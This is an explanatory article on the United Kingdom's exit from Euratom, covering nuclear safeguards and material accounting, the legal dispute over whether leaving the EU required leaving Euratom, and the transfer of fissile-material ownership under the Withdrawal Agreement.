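# The United Kingdom's Withdrawal from Euratom and the Safeguards Regime That Replaced It

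## Euratom, nuclear safeguards and the timetable of the UK's exit

The European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) is an international organisation that regulates civil nuclear activity in the member states of the European Union. The United Kingdom belonged to it from 1 January 1973 to 31 January 2020, and Euratom's rules continued to apply in the UK until 23:00 on 31 December 2020. Since then, a national regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), has checked British civil nuclear material in place of Euratom's inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that verifies the peaceful use of nuclear material worldwide, continues to inspect in the UK.

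Belgium, France, West Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands founded Euratom through a treaty signed in March 1957, which took effect on 1 January 1958. They feared a shortage of conventional fuel and wanted to share the high cost of nuclear energy, according to *BREXATOM* (Sudakovova, 2019). Euratom is legally distinct from the EU. However, it has the same members and works through the same Commission, Council and Court of Justice (UK government, *Euratom Exit Factsheet*, 2017).

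### What Euratom did for the UK

Euratom carried out inspections because its treaty requires the European Commission to satisfy itself that nobody diverts nuclear material from its declared use, and that the Community keeps any commitments it has made to outside suppliers about that material. Euratom also held legal title to the special fissile material (plutonium and enriched uranium) in British civil use, but the companies that lawfully held it had an unlimited right to use and consume it.

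Euratom also supervised supply. The Euratom Supply Agency has the exclusive right to conclude contracts for ores, source materials and special fissile materials within the Community, so in principle a British fuel buyer could not contract directly with a foreign mine or enrichment plant. For trade beyond the Community, Euratom signed nuclear cooperation agreements, treaties that set the conditions on which two parties exchange nuclear material, equipment and technology. These agreements covered British trade with the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan.

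Euratom also carried out research. When the UK joined, Euratom had laboratories at Ispra, Petten, Karlsruhe and Geel. A Member of Parliament asked whether the UK would be paying for work it already did at home, and the minister Tom Boardman replied that very little of it overlapped (Hansard, 1973). By the time of the exit, Euratom was also funding fusion research in the UK, at the Culham centre near Oxford (House of Commons Library, 2018). Its other tasks included setting common standards of radiation protection and maintaining a common market in nuclear goods.

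### What safeguards are

Plutonium and highly enriched uranium can be used in reactors or bombs. A country that holds them for civil purposes may promise that none will go into weapons, but its neighbours and suppliers will want evidence, which safeguards provide. Operators keep and report accounts of their material, and inspectors from outside the country compare the accounts with what is physically there. Seals and cameras monitor the material between visits.

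The explanatory notes to the UK government's *Nuclear Safeguards Act 2018* (2018) distinguish safeguards from nuclear safety, which is the prevention of accidents, and nuclear security, which is physical protection. If a can of plutonium oxide is in a store, a safety inspector checks whether it could leak or overheat, and a security inspector checks whether a thief could reach it. A safeguards inspector, the only one of the three who treats the state as a possible culprit, checks whether the can is there, whether it contains what the operator declared, and whether the operator or the government has moved some of the contents into a weapons programme.

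A state that meant to cheat could falsify its records, or leave them accurate and make undeclared plutonium in a declared reactor. Accounting is better suited to detecting falsified records. After Iraq developed a secret weapons programme despite routine inspections, the IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement giving it more information and wider access. The UK's protocol came into force in 2004. Even so, the IAEA does not offer certainty. Its 2022 glossary of safeguards terms refers to "credible assurances" and to deterring states through the risk of early detection.

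### How the accounts work

Nuclear accounting resembles stocktaking in a warehouse. Each plant consists of one or more material balance areas. The *Draft Nuclear Safeguards Regulations* (2018) define these as areas where the operator can determine the quantity of material in every transfer in or out, and can take a physical inventory when necessary. Under the regulations in force since the exit, an operator normally takes that inventory every calendar year and has 15 days to report the result.

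The calculation has four inputs. In the notation of the US Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted for*, a glossary entry based on the IAEA's own text, it is

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

where PB is the measured stock at the beginning, X the sum of increases, Y the sum of decreases and PE the measured stock at the end. The part in brackets is the book inventory, the amount that ought to be there. MUF stands for "material unaccounted for". Here is one year at an invented reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from spent fuel:

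| | Plutonium (kg) |
|---|---|
| Opening stock, measured | 100 |
| Receipts | +500 |
| Shipments | −480 |
| Book stock at year end | 120 |
| Closing stock, measured | 117 |
| Material unaccounted for | 3 |

Whether a gap of 3 kg is alarming depends on the kind of plant. A power station handles countable items such as sealed fuel assemblies, so its balance should come to zero, and any other result suggests a mistake or missing material. A reprocessing plant handles liquids and powders, and every weighing and chemical analysis carries some error, so the IAEA expects a difference. Its glossary lists the expected uncertainty in a balance as a standard deviation: 0.2% for uranium enrichment, 1% for plutonium in reprocessing and 25% for a separate waste store. One per cent of the 500 kg that entered the invented plant is 5 kg, so a gap of 3 kg is unremarkable. If the closing stock had measured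 100 kg, the gap would have been 20 kg, or four standard deviations. Random measurement error would produce a gap that large less than once in ten thousand balances, and the inspectors would want an explanation.

A theft of 3 kg would produce the same balance as the one in the table. Inspectors can add up the differences over several years, but this helps only to a limited extent. Ten annual losses of 3 kg make 30 kg, while ten independent errors of 5 kg combine to about 16 kg, so the total would still be less than two standard deviations from zero. Inspectors therefore never rely on the balance alone. ONR's guidance page *Nuclear Materials Balance* describes the figures as one indicator among several and points to separate measures against theft, such as restricted access and monitors that detect nuclear material at plant exits.

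British sites have published their inventory differences since 1977, with the sign reversed, so a minus means an apparent loss. Sellafield, the large reprocessing and storage site in Cumbria, recorded −38.172 kg of plutonium in ONR's *Inventory differences at UK civil nuclear sites in 2016/17*, and −38.460 kg in ONR's *Inventory differences at UK civil nuclear sites in 2018/19*. ONR stated that the 2016/17 figures showed no evidence of a leak, diversion or theft, and attributed such differences mainly to repeated measurement during complex processes. That explanation is plausible for a reprocessing site, but outside readers cannot test it because the table gives no expected uncertainty for the 38 kg. Sites can also record apparent gains without any real increase in plutonium, such as the 9.1 kg surplus for 1984–85 listed in a minister's answer in Hansard (1994).

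Sometimes a discrepancy in the accounts reflects a real loss of material, which can result from an accident rather than diversion. In the summer of 2004 a discrepancy slightly beyond the normal tolerance appeared in the accounts of Thorp, a reprocessing plant at Sellafield. The safeguards staff were not concerned, according to a US Department of Energy account of the accident. A much larger discrepancy followed in March 2005. In April the operator discovered the cause, a broken pipe that had been spilling dissolved fuel onto the floor of a shielded cell for at least eight months. Engineering X's *Towards a simpler and safer nuclear sector*, a case study of the leak, puts the spill at 83,000 litres, containing 22 tonnes of uranium and 160 kg of plutonium.

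An inventory difference can also exceed the expected error and still have a harmless cause. ONR's *Inventory differences at UK civil nuclear sites in 2024/25* lists an apparent loss of 5.605 tonnes of uranium at the Capenhurst site of the enrichment company Urenco. An investigation traced the problem to operational processes and accounted for all the material.

### Why a nuclear-armed state accepts safeguards

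Inspectors check the UK's civil plutonium for signs of a bomb programme, although the UK has had nuclear weapons since the 1950s and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 does not require it. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states (China, France, Russia, the UK and the US) and requires only the other parties to accept IAEA safeguards.

Those other parties complained that their nuclear industries would have to bear the burden of inspection while competitors in the weapon states escaped it. To meet this concern, all five weapon states have signed voluntary offer agreements, under which a state offers civil facilities or material and the IAEA chooses what to inspect. The UK's agreement, the earliest of the five, came into force on 14 August 1978. Sudakovova quotes its stated aim of encouraging wide adherence to the treaty by showing other states that safeguards would not put them at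 a commercial disadvantage. The British and American lists cover all civil facilities, whereas Russia and China offer only a few.

Under the Additional Protocol, the UK reports nuclear fuel-cycle research that it carries out with or for states without nuclear weapons. These reports can help the IAEA detect undeclared work in those states.

Trade gives a state with nuclear weapons a further reason to cooperate, since countries that export nuclear material and technology want assurance about what happens to them. While the UK belonged to Euratom, it also had to accept Euratom's own safeguards. The Euratom Treaty applies these equally to states with and without nuclear weapons, and they cover all nuclear material except that intended for defence needs.

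IAEA inspections therefore have a narrower purpose in the UK than in, say, Spain. In Spain the agency looks for any sign of weapons work anywhere in the country, while in the UK it checks that civil material at the facilities it has selected stays under safeguards, unless the government withdraws it for national security reasons, as the agreement allows. By 2017 such withdrawals involved only small quantities, for uses such as instrument calibration and radiation shielding, according to the UK government's *Euratom Exit Factsheet* (2017).

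### Who checked what before 2021

ONR, Euratom and the IAEA all oversaw operators, and ONR, the national body, had the smallest role. It passed operators' reports to Euratom and received notice of each inspection and a copy of Euratom's follow-up letter. In most countries a state authority keeps the national accounts of nuclear material, but the UK government's *Nuclear Safeguards Bill Fact Sheet* (2018) on inspections makes clear that Euratom kept them for the UK.

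Euratom first used software to check that each declaration was on time and consistent, and to match every declared shipment between material balance areas anywhere in the EU with a declared receipt. Inspectors then compared the declarations with the plant's accounting records, and the accounting records with its operating records. On site, they verified the stock by measuring and sampling it, and at large plants they also relied on cameras and tamper-proof seals.

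How often Euratom inspectors visited depended on the material. They were at Sellafield in three weeks out of four and visited enrichment plants monthly, while some small holders went several years between visits. In 2014 Euratom carried out about 220 inspections among more than 100 British facilities and other duty holders. These took about 1,000 person-days, or between four and five per inspection.

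The European Commission could also take action against a company directly. In February 2006, after the Thorp leak, it issued a formal decision to the operator of Sellafield about the adequacy of the operator's accounting and reporting. The *Commission Decision of 15 February 2006* (2006) made no finding that material had been lost or diverted.

Through Euratom, the IAEA received accounting reports and basic design information for every civil facility on the British list. It could inspect any of them but chose only some. In 2017 these included the parts of Sellafield that held separated plutonium and the centrifuge enrichment plant at Capenhurst. The IAEA and Euratom made some visits together to avoid duplicating work. The IAEA also verified Euratom's activities by observing them, according to the Arms Control Association's *Brexit Has Nuclear Consequences for UK*. Euratom's inspectors, whose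 organisation the UK was about to leave, did most of the routine work.

### Timeline of the exit

- **23 June 2016.** A majority of voters in a referendum choose to leave the European Union. The question on the ballot paper does not mention Euratom.
- **26 January 2017.** The government introduces the bill that will authorise notice to leave the EU, and makes known that the notice will cover Euratom too, a step whose legal necessity is in dispute.
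- **29 March 2017.** Prime Minister Theresa May gives formal notice of withdrawal from both organisations.
- **26 June 2018.** The Nuclear Safeguards Act, which creates the legal framework for a domestic safeguards regime, becomes law.
- **31 January 2020.** The UK leaves the EU and Euratom in law, ten months after the date first planned. A transition period begins the next day, during which Euratom's rules still apply in the UK.
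- **31 December 2020.** The transition period ends at 23:00, and ONR takes over as the UK's safeguards authority.

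## Whether leaving the EU required leaving Euratom

The British government disclosed in the explanatory notes to the bill of 26 January 2017 that it intended to leave Euratom. The bill itself, which authorised notice of withdrawal from the EU under Article 50 of the Treaty on European Union, did not mention Euratom. The notes, which are not part of the law, explained that "EU" in the bill included Euratom because a 2008 Act had defined the term that way. *Uncertainty For Nuclear Industry As UK Confirms Plans To Leave Euratom* (Dalton, 2017) reported the next day that the government had not previously said whether it would leave.

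The nuclear industry wanted to stay in Euratom. Tom Greatrex, head of the Nuclear Industry Association, said it had made this "crystal clear" to ministers (World Nuclear News, *UK nuclear industry faces prospect of Euratom exit*). If the UK had to leave, he wanted it to remain a member until it had replaced Euratom's agreements with the United States, Japan, Canada and others. Horizon, a Hitachi subsidiary planning a power station on Anglesey, was less worried and expected the government to resolve the problems without delaying its project. Livens, Matthews and Abram, three nuclear scientists at Manchester, complained in *Euratom and leaving the European Union* (2017) that the government appeared to have consulted neither researchers nor industry. They thought most of the effects would be manageable, but expected serious disruption to the movement of nuclear material across the border.

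Parliament initially paid little attention to Euratom. The Scottish National Party MP Peter Grant later complained that only one Conservative backbencher had mentioned it on the first full day of debate on the bill, nine hours into a sitting of almost 11. In February an opposition amendment to keep the UK in Euratom lost by 49 votes. Parallel Parliament's *European Union (Notification of Withdrawal) Bill Debate* (2017) transcribes the House of Lords debate of 1 March, in which the Liberal Democrat Lord Teverson proposed removing Euratom from the withdrawal notice. Another peer asked whether the exit from Euratom had caught the government unprepared. The minister, Lord Keen, replied that this government was never caught unprepared, and Teverson withdrew his amendment.

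### The government's case

Keen, the government's law officer for Scotland, told peers that the EU and Euratom were "uniquely legally joined" because they share institutions, according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament. British ministers, commissioners, MEPs and judges took part in these institutions without distinguishing EU business from Euratom business. To stay in Euratom after leaving the EU, the UK would therefore need changes to the Euratom Treaty, and Keen doubted that the other 27 states would negotiate them, particularly for a temporary arrangement.

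Keen also argued that people had voted in the referendum to leave the EU's institutions, and that the UK could not do so while it remained in Euratom. Teverson answered that the ballot paper had asked only about the European Union. Keen's argument was about the government's mandate and has no bearing on what the treaties allowed.

Greg Clark, the business secretary, told a Commons committee that the Article 50 notice would have been "defective" if it had not covered Euratom. David Jones, a former Brexit department minister, told MPs in July 2017 that notice to leave the EU would have taken the UK out of Euratom automatically. Both statements appear in Parallel Parliament's *Wednesday 12th July 2017* (2017). They are hard to reconcile, because if the notice covered Euratom automatically, failing to mention Euratom could not have made it defective. The government had not published its legal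 advice, and the Conservative MP Ed Vaizey asked it to share at least a summary.

The 2008 Act also does little to answer the question. It settled what "EU" meant in British statutes, and so what Parliament had authorised the prime minister to do. *The dangers of fission* (2017), an analysis from the London barristers' chambers Monckton Chambers, points out that whether a state could leave the EU and stay in Euratom was a question of European law.

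### What Article 106a allows

The Euratom Treaty has no exit clause of its own. However, the Treaty of Lisbon added Article 106a, which lists provisions of the EU treaties that "shall apply to this Treaty", including the exit clause in Article 50. Both sides accepted this but disagreed about whether it made leaving the EU and leaving Euratom a single act.

Under the second paragraph of Article 106a, references to the Union in the borrowed provisions become references to Euratom, and references to the EU treaties become references to the Euratom Treaty. Article 50 allows any member state to "decide to withdraw from the Union", so with the substitution it allows any member state to decide to withdraw from Euratom. Leech and Cowen, nuclear lawyers at Prospect Law, argue in *Brexit and Euratom* that this creates a similar but separate exit. They add that if the drafters had wanted one process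 for both organisations, they would have inserted Euratom into Article 50 alongside the EU instead of replacing the EU with it. The law firm McDermott had read the clause the same way after the referendum. Its *Brexit Versus Euratom* says that notice to leave the EU has no legal effect on membership of Euratom, although the firm thought that a clean split might prove unworkable.

Theresa May's letter of 29 March 2017 is consistent with the EU and Euratom exits being legally separate. After giving notice for the EU, she wrote "I hereby notify" a second time for Euratom, citing Article 50(2) as applied by Article 106a. Monckton Chambers infers that she did not think the first notification was enough. The letter is only weak evidence about the law, because a careful drafter who was unsure whether one notification covered both would have written the same letter.

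*The UK's relationship with Euratom*, an autumn 2017 briefing by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills, also concludes that the law did not require the UK to leave Euratom when it left the EU. However, one of its supporting points is wrong. It says that May's withdrawal letter does not mention Article 106a, but the letter cites the article by number.

The wording of Article 106a allows separate notices of withdrawal from the EU and Euratom, but it is harder to see how it allows a country to belong to Euratom alone. Besides Article 50, it applies to Euratom ten other articles of the Treaty on European Union and dozens from the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, most of them about the institutions. In *The UK Brexits Euratom*, published in January 2017, the law professor Steve Peers argued that a country that left the EU but stayed in Euratom would therefore still have members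 of the European Parliament, a commissioner, a role in the Council and judges at the EU courts. He found it hard to believe that the drafters had intended this, and concluded that a state leaving the EU must leave Euratom too.

His argument is the best reply to Leech and Cowen because the substitution that gives Euratom its own exit also applies to the articles on institutions. A reader who takes it literally for Article 50 must also take it literally for the European Parliament. The list also includes Article 49, on joining, so by the same logic a country could apply to join Euratom but not the EU.

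The lawyers disagreed less than MPs sometimes suggested. Monckton Chambers leaned towards Peers's view that a state leaving the EU had to leave Euratom too, but conceded that the position was not entirely clear. Peers himself was more tentative by July. In *Euratom* (2017), an article for Prospect, he set out both readings without choosing between them and called staying in "awkward". Herbert Smith Freehills accepted that the UK could stay only if the treaty changed, but thought the difficulties could be overcome. The treaty would need new rules on how the UK chose its representatives, how they took part in the institutions for Euratom business alone, and what a country outside the EU paid into Euratom's budget.

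Leech and Cowen seem to be right that the UK could have given notice to leave the EU in March 2017 without giving notice to leave Euratom. But Peers is more convincing about the consequences. Once the UK left the EU, its membership of Euratom would have depended on institutions in which it no longer had a workable place, and fixing that would have required the other members' agreement. Keen could only predict that they would refuse.

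Holding back the notice might still have helped. Article 50 sets a two-year limit, which the other members can extend only by unanimous decision. Leech and Cowen argued that by giving notice at once, the government turned a problem shared by all of Euratom's members into one that Britain had to solve by a deadline. Leech called it a "tactical own goal". Without the notice, the prospect of an anomalous member in Euratom but outside the EU in March 2019 would have given the other members their own reasons to negotiate.

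Supporters of the government's position also cited the European Commission. In July 2017 the Conservative MP Sir William Cash quoted a Commission position paper from June, under which the Euratom Treaty would cease to apply to the UK on the date of withdrawal. He considered this definitive. But the UK had already given notice to leave both the EU and Euratom, so the Commission's statement would have been true even if leaving each required a separate notice.

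No court decided whether leaving the EU required leaving Euratom. Only the Court of Justice could have ruled definitively, and Monckton Chambers suspected that ministers were keen to avoid such a ruling. If ministers had said plainly that the law left them no choice, an opponent could have challenged the decision as a legal error, and British judges would have had good reason to refer the question to the Court of Justice. This would explain why Jesse Norman, the energy minister, called the notice a "regrettable necessity" without saying whether the necessity was legal or political.

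Once May had sent the letter, anyone who wanted the UK to stay in Euratom also had to show that it could revoke the Euratom part of its notice. Kenneth Armstrong, a professor of EU law at Cambridge, observed in July 2017 that it was unclear from Article 50 whether a state could amend or revoke its notice. He added that if the UK could change its mind about Euratom, it could change its mind about Brexit. In December 2018, the Court of Justice held in the Wightman case that a state could revoke its notice to leave the EU, without the other members' consent, at any time before withdrawal took effect. The court did not rule on whether the UK could revoke its Euratom notice while still leaving the EU.

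### The objection to the Court of Justice

The European Court of Justice has the final say on the meaning of both the EU treaties and the Euratom Treaty. Staying in Euratom would therefore have broken May's promise to the 2016 Conservative Party conference that the UK was not leaving the EU only to return to the Court's jurisdiction (quoted in Tsiftsoglou, 2017, *Why May can't have it all*).

Keen denied in the Lords that hostility to the Court was the reason for leaving, but James Chapman, a former chief of staff to the Brexit secretary David Davis, blamed an "absolutist position" on the Court. He was quoted from an interview in BrexitCentral's *We can't pick and choose the bits of EU membership we like*, which itself defends the exit. Cowen told the Commons energy committee that the government's aim was political, not legal. The committee agreed at least in part. It described the exit from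 Euratom as an unfortunate and perhaps unforeseen consequence of May's objective, according to Wired-Gov's *Government must act urgently to end Brexit risk to nuclear industry* (2017).

Chapman's account carries some weight because he had worked in the department responsible, but nobody outside government can check it without the legal advice. The two explanations are compatible, since a government that had already ruled out the Court's jurisdiction had little reason to look for a legal route to staying in Euratom. Peers made a similar point in January 2017, saying that ministers would want to leave both organisations together even if his reading of the treaty was wrong.

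In practice the Court had had little effect on the UK under the Euratom Treaty. Armstrong knew of only a handful of rulings, mostly about protecting workers from radiation. Cash, a prominent supporter of Brexit, suggested that a tribunal including a retired European judge and a retired British one could settle future disputes.

Immigration was another obstacle. May's government wanted control over who came to work in the UK, but Articles 96 and 97 of the Euratom Treaty prohibit nationality restrictions on skilled nuclear jobs and on work building nuclear installations. Leech and Cowen considered this far removed from the EU's general free movement of people. Even the free-market Institute of Economic Affairs, which defended the government's course, did not think that accepting the Court and the free movement of specialists would be a huge burden if both applied only to the nuclear sector.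 Its greater concern, in *Fallout from Euratom scare stories shouldn't be allowed to derail Brexit* (2017), was the precedent. If the government withdrew its Euratom notice, opponents of Brexit could argue that it was not too late to withdraw the notice to leave the EU.

### The alternatives

Euratom became a more serious problem for May after she lost her majority in the June 2017 general election, because enough Conservative MPs were reportedly ready to rebel over it to defeat the government. On 12 July, MPs from several parties urged ministers to reconsider. Some were worried about supplies of medical isotopes or the future of fusion research at Culham. Vaizey pointed out that Dominic Cummings, who had run the campaign to leave the EU, opposed leaving Euratom.

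Labour's Alan Whitehead raised the Hinkley Point C power station, then under construction in Somerset. He argued that leaving Euratom without a replacement could count as a change of treaty arrangements that shut the project down, allowing its French and Chinese backers to claim up to £20 billion under a 2016 agreement. The minister did not address this in his reply.

MPs and lawyers discussed four arrangements:

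| Arrangement | What the UK would have kept | What it would have lost or had to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Full membership | Everything, with no time limit | Treaty changes, the Court, free movement of nuclear specialists |
| Later exit or long transition | Nearly everything, for a limited period | The Court until the period ended, and probably no vote |
| Association like Switzerland's | Joint research, including fusion | Loss of Euratom's inspections and nuclear common market; the Court and free movement of specialists |
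| Cooperation agreement, like those of the US or Japan | Agreed terms for nuclear trade with Euratom | Loss of inspections, the common market and automatic access to research |

Delaying the exit had the most support among those who accepted that the UK would eventually leave Euratom. Vince Zabielski, a lawyer at Pillsbury, suggested that the UK and the EU agree to start the Euratom exit three to five years after the EU exit. *Leaving the EU*, the Commons Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy Committee's report of 2 May 2017, warned that any gap between leaving Euratom and securing new arrangements would severely inhibit nuclear trade and research. The committee recommended delaying the exit to give the industry more time. If that proved impossible, it wanted a transition, perhaps longer than the three years that the European Parliament had proposed. Its chair, Iain Wright, thought that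 Theresa May had made long-term membership politically unfeasible.

A delay needed the other members' agreement. Herbert Smith Freehills warned that anti-nuclear states such as Austria might be difficult, and that asking for more time would give the other side leverage in the wider negotiations. In *Brexit*, a report on energy security, a House of Lords committee asked the government to examine a transition for Euratom alone. There was no separate transition, and Euratom's rules lapsed in the UK when the general Brexit transition ended. The industry still had 21 months more than under the original timetable.

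Many MPs favoured what they called associate membership, on the Swiss model. No such status exists, as Phinnemore explained in *There's no such thing as 'associate membership' of Euratom*. Switzerland takes part in Euratom research programmes and has had an agreement on fusion and plasma physics since 1978. Angela Hepworth of the energy company EDF told the Lords committee that similar terms would greatly benefit research but would not solve her company's main problem, which was moving fuel, components, information and staff across borders.

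The UK could have asked for more than Switzerland had. Article 206 of the Euratom Treaty permits association agreements with "reciprocal rights and obligations" and sets few limits on their content. Walter Hallstein, the first president of the European Commission, used to say that association could be anything from membership minus one per cent to a trade and cooperation agreement plus one per cent. Ukraine's 2014 agreement covers nuclear safety, research and trade in nuclear materials. John Howell, the MP whose constituency included Culham, told the Commons that the agreement involved no free movement of nuclear scientists and left disputes to Ukrainian courts.

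According to Phinnemore, the drafters of the association clause had the UK in mind in the 1950s and consulted the British government on an earlier version. But an associate has no part in Euratom's decisions and usually has to adapt to European rules. The Council would also have had to approve an association agreement unanimously, so Austria could have vetoed it.

An ordinary cooperation agreement was easier to obtain because, according to Herbert Smith Freehills, it required the support of only 55% of member states, representing 65% of the EU's population. In March 2017, Keen had pointed to agreements of this kind as the way to work with Euratom after leaving. Under such an agreement, the UK would have to inspect its own nuclear material and would have no automatic place in Euratom's research.

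The Commons energy committee returned to the subject in December 2017 under a new chair, Rachel Reeves. Wired-Gov's *UK should stay within Euratom regime and ECJ jurisdiction* reports that the committee recommended a close association with Euratom and argued that the government should not risk the benefits of the Euratom regime by sticking strictly to its position on the Court. Reeves said that nobody had argued for leaving Euratom during the inquiry. In January 2018 the government announced that it would seek a "close and effective association" with Euratom.

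## The transfer of ownership of nuclear material in 2020

At 23:00 on 31 December 2020, Euratom stopped owning the plutonium and enriched uranium in civil use in the UK. Ownership passed to the companies and public bodies that already had the right to use the material, and none of it had to move. The change was simple because Euratom had left nearly all the benefits and risks of ownership to these users.

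### What Euratom owned

Under Article 86 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016), Euratom owns all special fissile material that a member state or company produces or imports, as long as Euratom safeguards apply to it. Those safeguards exclude defence material, so Euratom did not own the plutonium in the British weapons programme. *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026), by the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), an independent group of nuclear experts, puts that plutonium at about 3.2 tonnes.

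Under Article 91, national law determines who owns everything Euratom does not, including ores, natural uranium and reactors. A British power company could own natural uranium but would lose title to Euratom when a plant enriched it. Euratom would also own the plutonium that later formed in the company's reactor.

Article 87 gave the company an unlimited right to use and consume this material. The right to consume was essential because running a reactor destroys part of its fuel. The company still had to comply with safeguards, health and safety rules, and the Euratom Supply Agency's right of option, which gave the agency first claim on newly produced material.

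The treaty also requires the Supply Agency to keep a Special Fissile Materials Financial Account. If a company separated plutonium worth £1 million from spent fuel, Euratom would become the owner, so the agency would credit the company with £1 million and debit Euratom. Euratom would then leave the plutonium with the company, so the agency would make the opposite entries. The entries would cancel out, and nobody would pay anything. If the plutonium later gained or lost value, the company would bear the whole gain or loss under Article 89.

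### Whether the title mattered

Most of Euratom's power over nuclear material came from parts of the treaty other than its ownership provisions. The safeguards chapter gave Euratom's inspectors access to places, records and staff. It also allowed the European Commission to order a company to deposit surplus plutonium in a supervised store. The Commission's most severe penalty for breaking the safeguards rules was to take away a company's material. That penalty and the Supply Agency's exclusive right to conclude supply contracts both covered natural uranium, which Euratom did not own, so neither power can have depended on ownership.

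Euratom also inspected plutonium and enriched uranium that belonged to owners outside the Community. Under Article 75, if an outside customer sends material into the Community for processing and then takes it back, Euratom safeguards apply while the material is in the Community, but the ownership rules do not.

The Court of Justice considered this exemption in 2006, in a dispute over uranium enriched at a German plant. Industrias Nucleares do Brasil, a Brazilian nuclear company, had leased the uranium to a Denver trading firm that went bankrupt in 1995. A Texas power company and the Swiss bank UBS also claimed it, Nuclear Engineering International reported. The Brazilian company argued that because nobody had asked the Commission for permission to export the uranium, the material had legally remained under EU control and therefore still belonged to the company. The Court rejected this argument.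 It ruled that enrichment counts as "processing" under Article 75, according to Times Higher Education's *Uranium enrichment comes within "processing" under Euratom Treaty* (2006).

British ministers had also treated the users as the real owners. In a 2013 press notice, *Plutonium deal brings security benefits*, the UK government announced that the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority (NDA), the public body responsible for Sellafield, would take "ownership" of about 750 kg of plutonium from German utilities. The plutonium was already in the UK, and Euratom held the formal title before and after the deal, so the NDA was acquiring the right to use it. According to the UK government, the Euratom Supply Agency had approved an earlier NDA deal with German utilities, so that deal had needed more than a private contract. But the agency's authority came from the treaty's chapter on supply.

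Arguably, title also had legal weight, since an owner has an interest in protecting its property from theft. In November 1978 the Court of Justice ruled on a planned IAEA convention on the physical protection of nuclear material. Tony Benn, the energy secretary, told MPs in January 1979 that the Community would have to be associated with its members in accepting the convention (Hansard, 1979). The ruling worried at least one MP, David Stoddart, who asked the government in July what it had concluded about the effect on the ownership and movement of fissile material and on the defence of nuclear sites. The new energy secretary, David Howell, replied that the issues were complex and that the government was still considering them (Hansard, 1979). Benn, however, had described the Commission's role in terms of its safeguards duties and had insisted that protecting material in the UK was a British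 responsibility.

Ownership also affected what a company could sell. The Supply Agency had an option to acquire ownership of natural uranium, but only the right to use special fissile material, because Euratom already owned that material. A company could trade its right to use plutonium, but under Article 86 neither the company nor its buyer could become the plutonium's full legal owner while it remained in the Community.

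Negotiators had taken the question of ownership seriously in the 1950s. The *Memorandum on the ownership of fissile material in Euratom* (1957), by the Secretariat of the Euratom Group, dates from 1 February 1957, less than two months before the treaty was signed. The Council's archive holds it in a file mainly about the military use of nuclear energy, which suggests that the negotiators connected ownership with the control of weapons material. Yet the final text gave Euratom little protection against a member with nuclear weapons. It ties ownership to safeguards and exempts defence material from safeguards, so a state that moved plutonium into its weapons programme would apparently also have ended Euratom's title to it.

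Euratom's ownership of the material seems to have been mostly nominal. It supported the common supply system and may have strengthened Euratom's position in international negotiations, but inspectors did not need it to do their work.

### The terms of the Withdrawal Agreement

The UK and the EU settled the nuclear consequences of the exit in Title IX (Articles 79 to 85) of the *Agreement on the withdrawal of the United Kingdom*. Article 79 contains definitions.

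Article 83 ended Euratom's ownership of special fissile material in the UK at the close of the transition period. The material became the property of whoever then held the unlimited right to use it. The article does not require these new owners to pay for the material, which is consistent with their having already borne every gain and loss in its value.

The same rule applied if the user was an EU member state or a company established in one. A German or Italian utility with plutonium at Sellafield became its full owner. However, Article 83 let Euratom keep several rights over such material:

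- It can require the owner to deposit the material with the Supply Agency or in a store that the Commission supervises or could supervise.
- It can conclude contracts to supply the material to buyers in the UK or in other countries outside the EU.
- It can apply most of the article on exports in its safeguards regulation.
- It can exercise any other right that the Euratom Treaty gives it as an owner.

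In addition, the owner's home state must authorise any export of the material to a country outside the EU.

The last right on the list is unusual because it lets Euratom act as an owner of material it no longer owns. According to the article, its purpose is to protect Euratom's common supply policy and nuclear market, including the level of safeguards on the material. Without these terms, a European utility with plutonium at Sellafield could have sold it free of supply rules that would have applied to the same plutonium in France. Their inclusion is some evidence that the EU did not regard ownership as wholly nominal, although the last right may have been added only as a precaution in case the others left a gap.

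Euratom would find it hard to use its right to demand a deposit. The Commission no longer supervises stores in the UK, so a deposit would normally mean moving plutonium to the EU under heavy security, with British cooperation. The article also makes the right subject to the two sides' general duty of good faith.

Under Article 80, the UK alone became responsible for ensuring that nuclear material on its territory, including material belonging to foreign companies, complied with international rules on safety, safeguards, physical protection and waste. Article 81 committed the UK to a safeguards regime with "equivalent effectiveness and coverage" to Euratom's. This promise to the EU replaced the UK's obligations as a Euratom member.

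Some of the material also carried obligations to countries outside the EU. Countries such as Australia and Canada export uranium under conditions that can still apply after it is enriched and used, and can extend to the plutonium made from it. Euratom had accepted such conditions in its own agreements. Article 82 required the UK to meet them for any material or equipment on its territory, or to agree other arrangements with the supplier. The UK agreed other arrangements through new trade treaties.

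Article 84 transferred Euratom's safeguards equipment in the UK to British ownership. The UK did not have to pay for the plutonium, but it had to reimburse the EU for the equipment at the value recorded in the EU's consolidated accounts for 2020. Such accounts normally reduce the value of equipment as it ages, so this would have cost the UK less than buying everything new. The transfer also allowed the equipment to stay in place when ONR took over. The UK assumed any liabilities attached to the equipment.

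Under Article 85, the UK kept ultimate responsibility for British spent fuel and radioactive waste that was in an EU country when the transition ended. This responsibility rests on parts of a 2011 Euratom directive, whose general rule is that a country that sends spent fuel abroad for reprocessing remains responsible for disposing of the resulting waste. Article 85 has no equivalent provision for EU waste in the UK, probably because the directive still binds EU members.

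The UK and Euratom signed a wider nuclear cooperation agreement in December 2020. Its preamble refers to Title IX for the issues arising from their separation (European Union, 2020).

### Two containers at Sellafield

Two identical containers of plutonium oxide stored side by side at Sellafield can illustrate the effect. The NDA has the right to use the plutonium in one, while an electricity company in an EU country has the right to use the plutonium in the other, which came from spent fuel the company sent to the UK for reprocessing.

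| | Both containers before exit | NDA's container after exit | EU utility's container after exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Legal owner** | Euratom | NDA | The utility |
| **Right of use** | NDA for one, the utility for the other | NDA | The utility |
| **Routine inspector** | Euratom | ONR | ONR |
| **Sale to a British buyer** | Needs the Supply Agency | Does not need the Supply Agency | Supply Agency still has the right to conclude the contract |
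| **Export outside the UK and the EU** | Through the Supply Agency, with the Commission's authorisation | British export controls | Authorisation from the utility's home state, besides British export controls |
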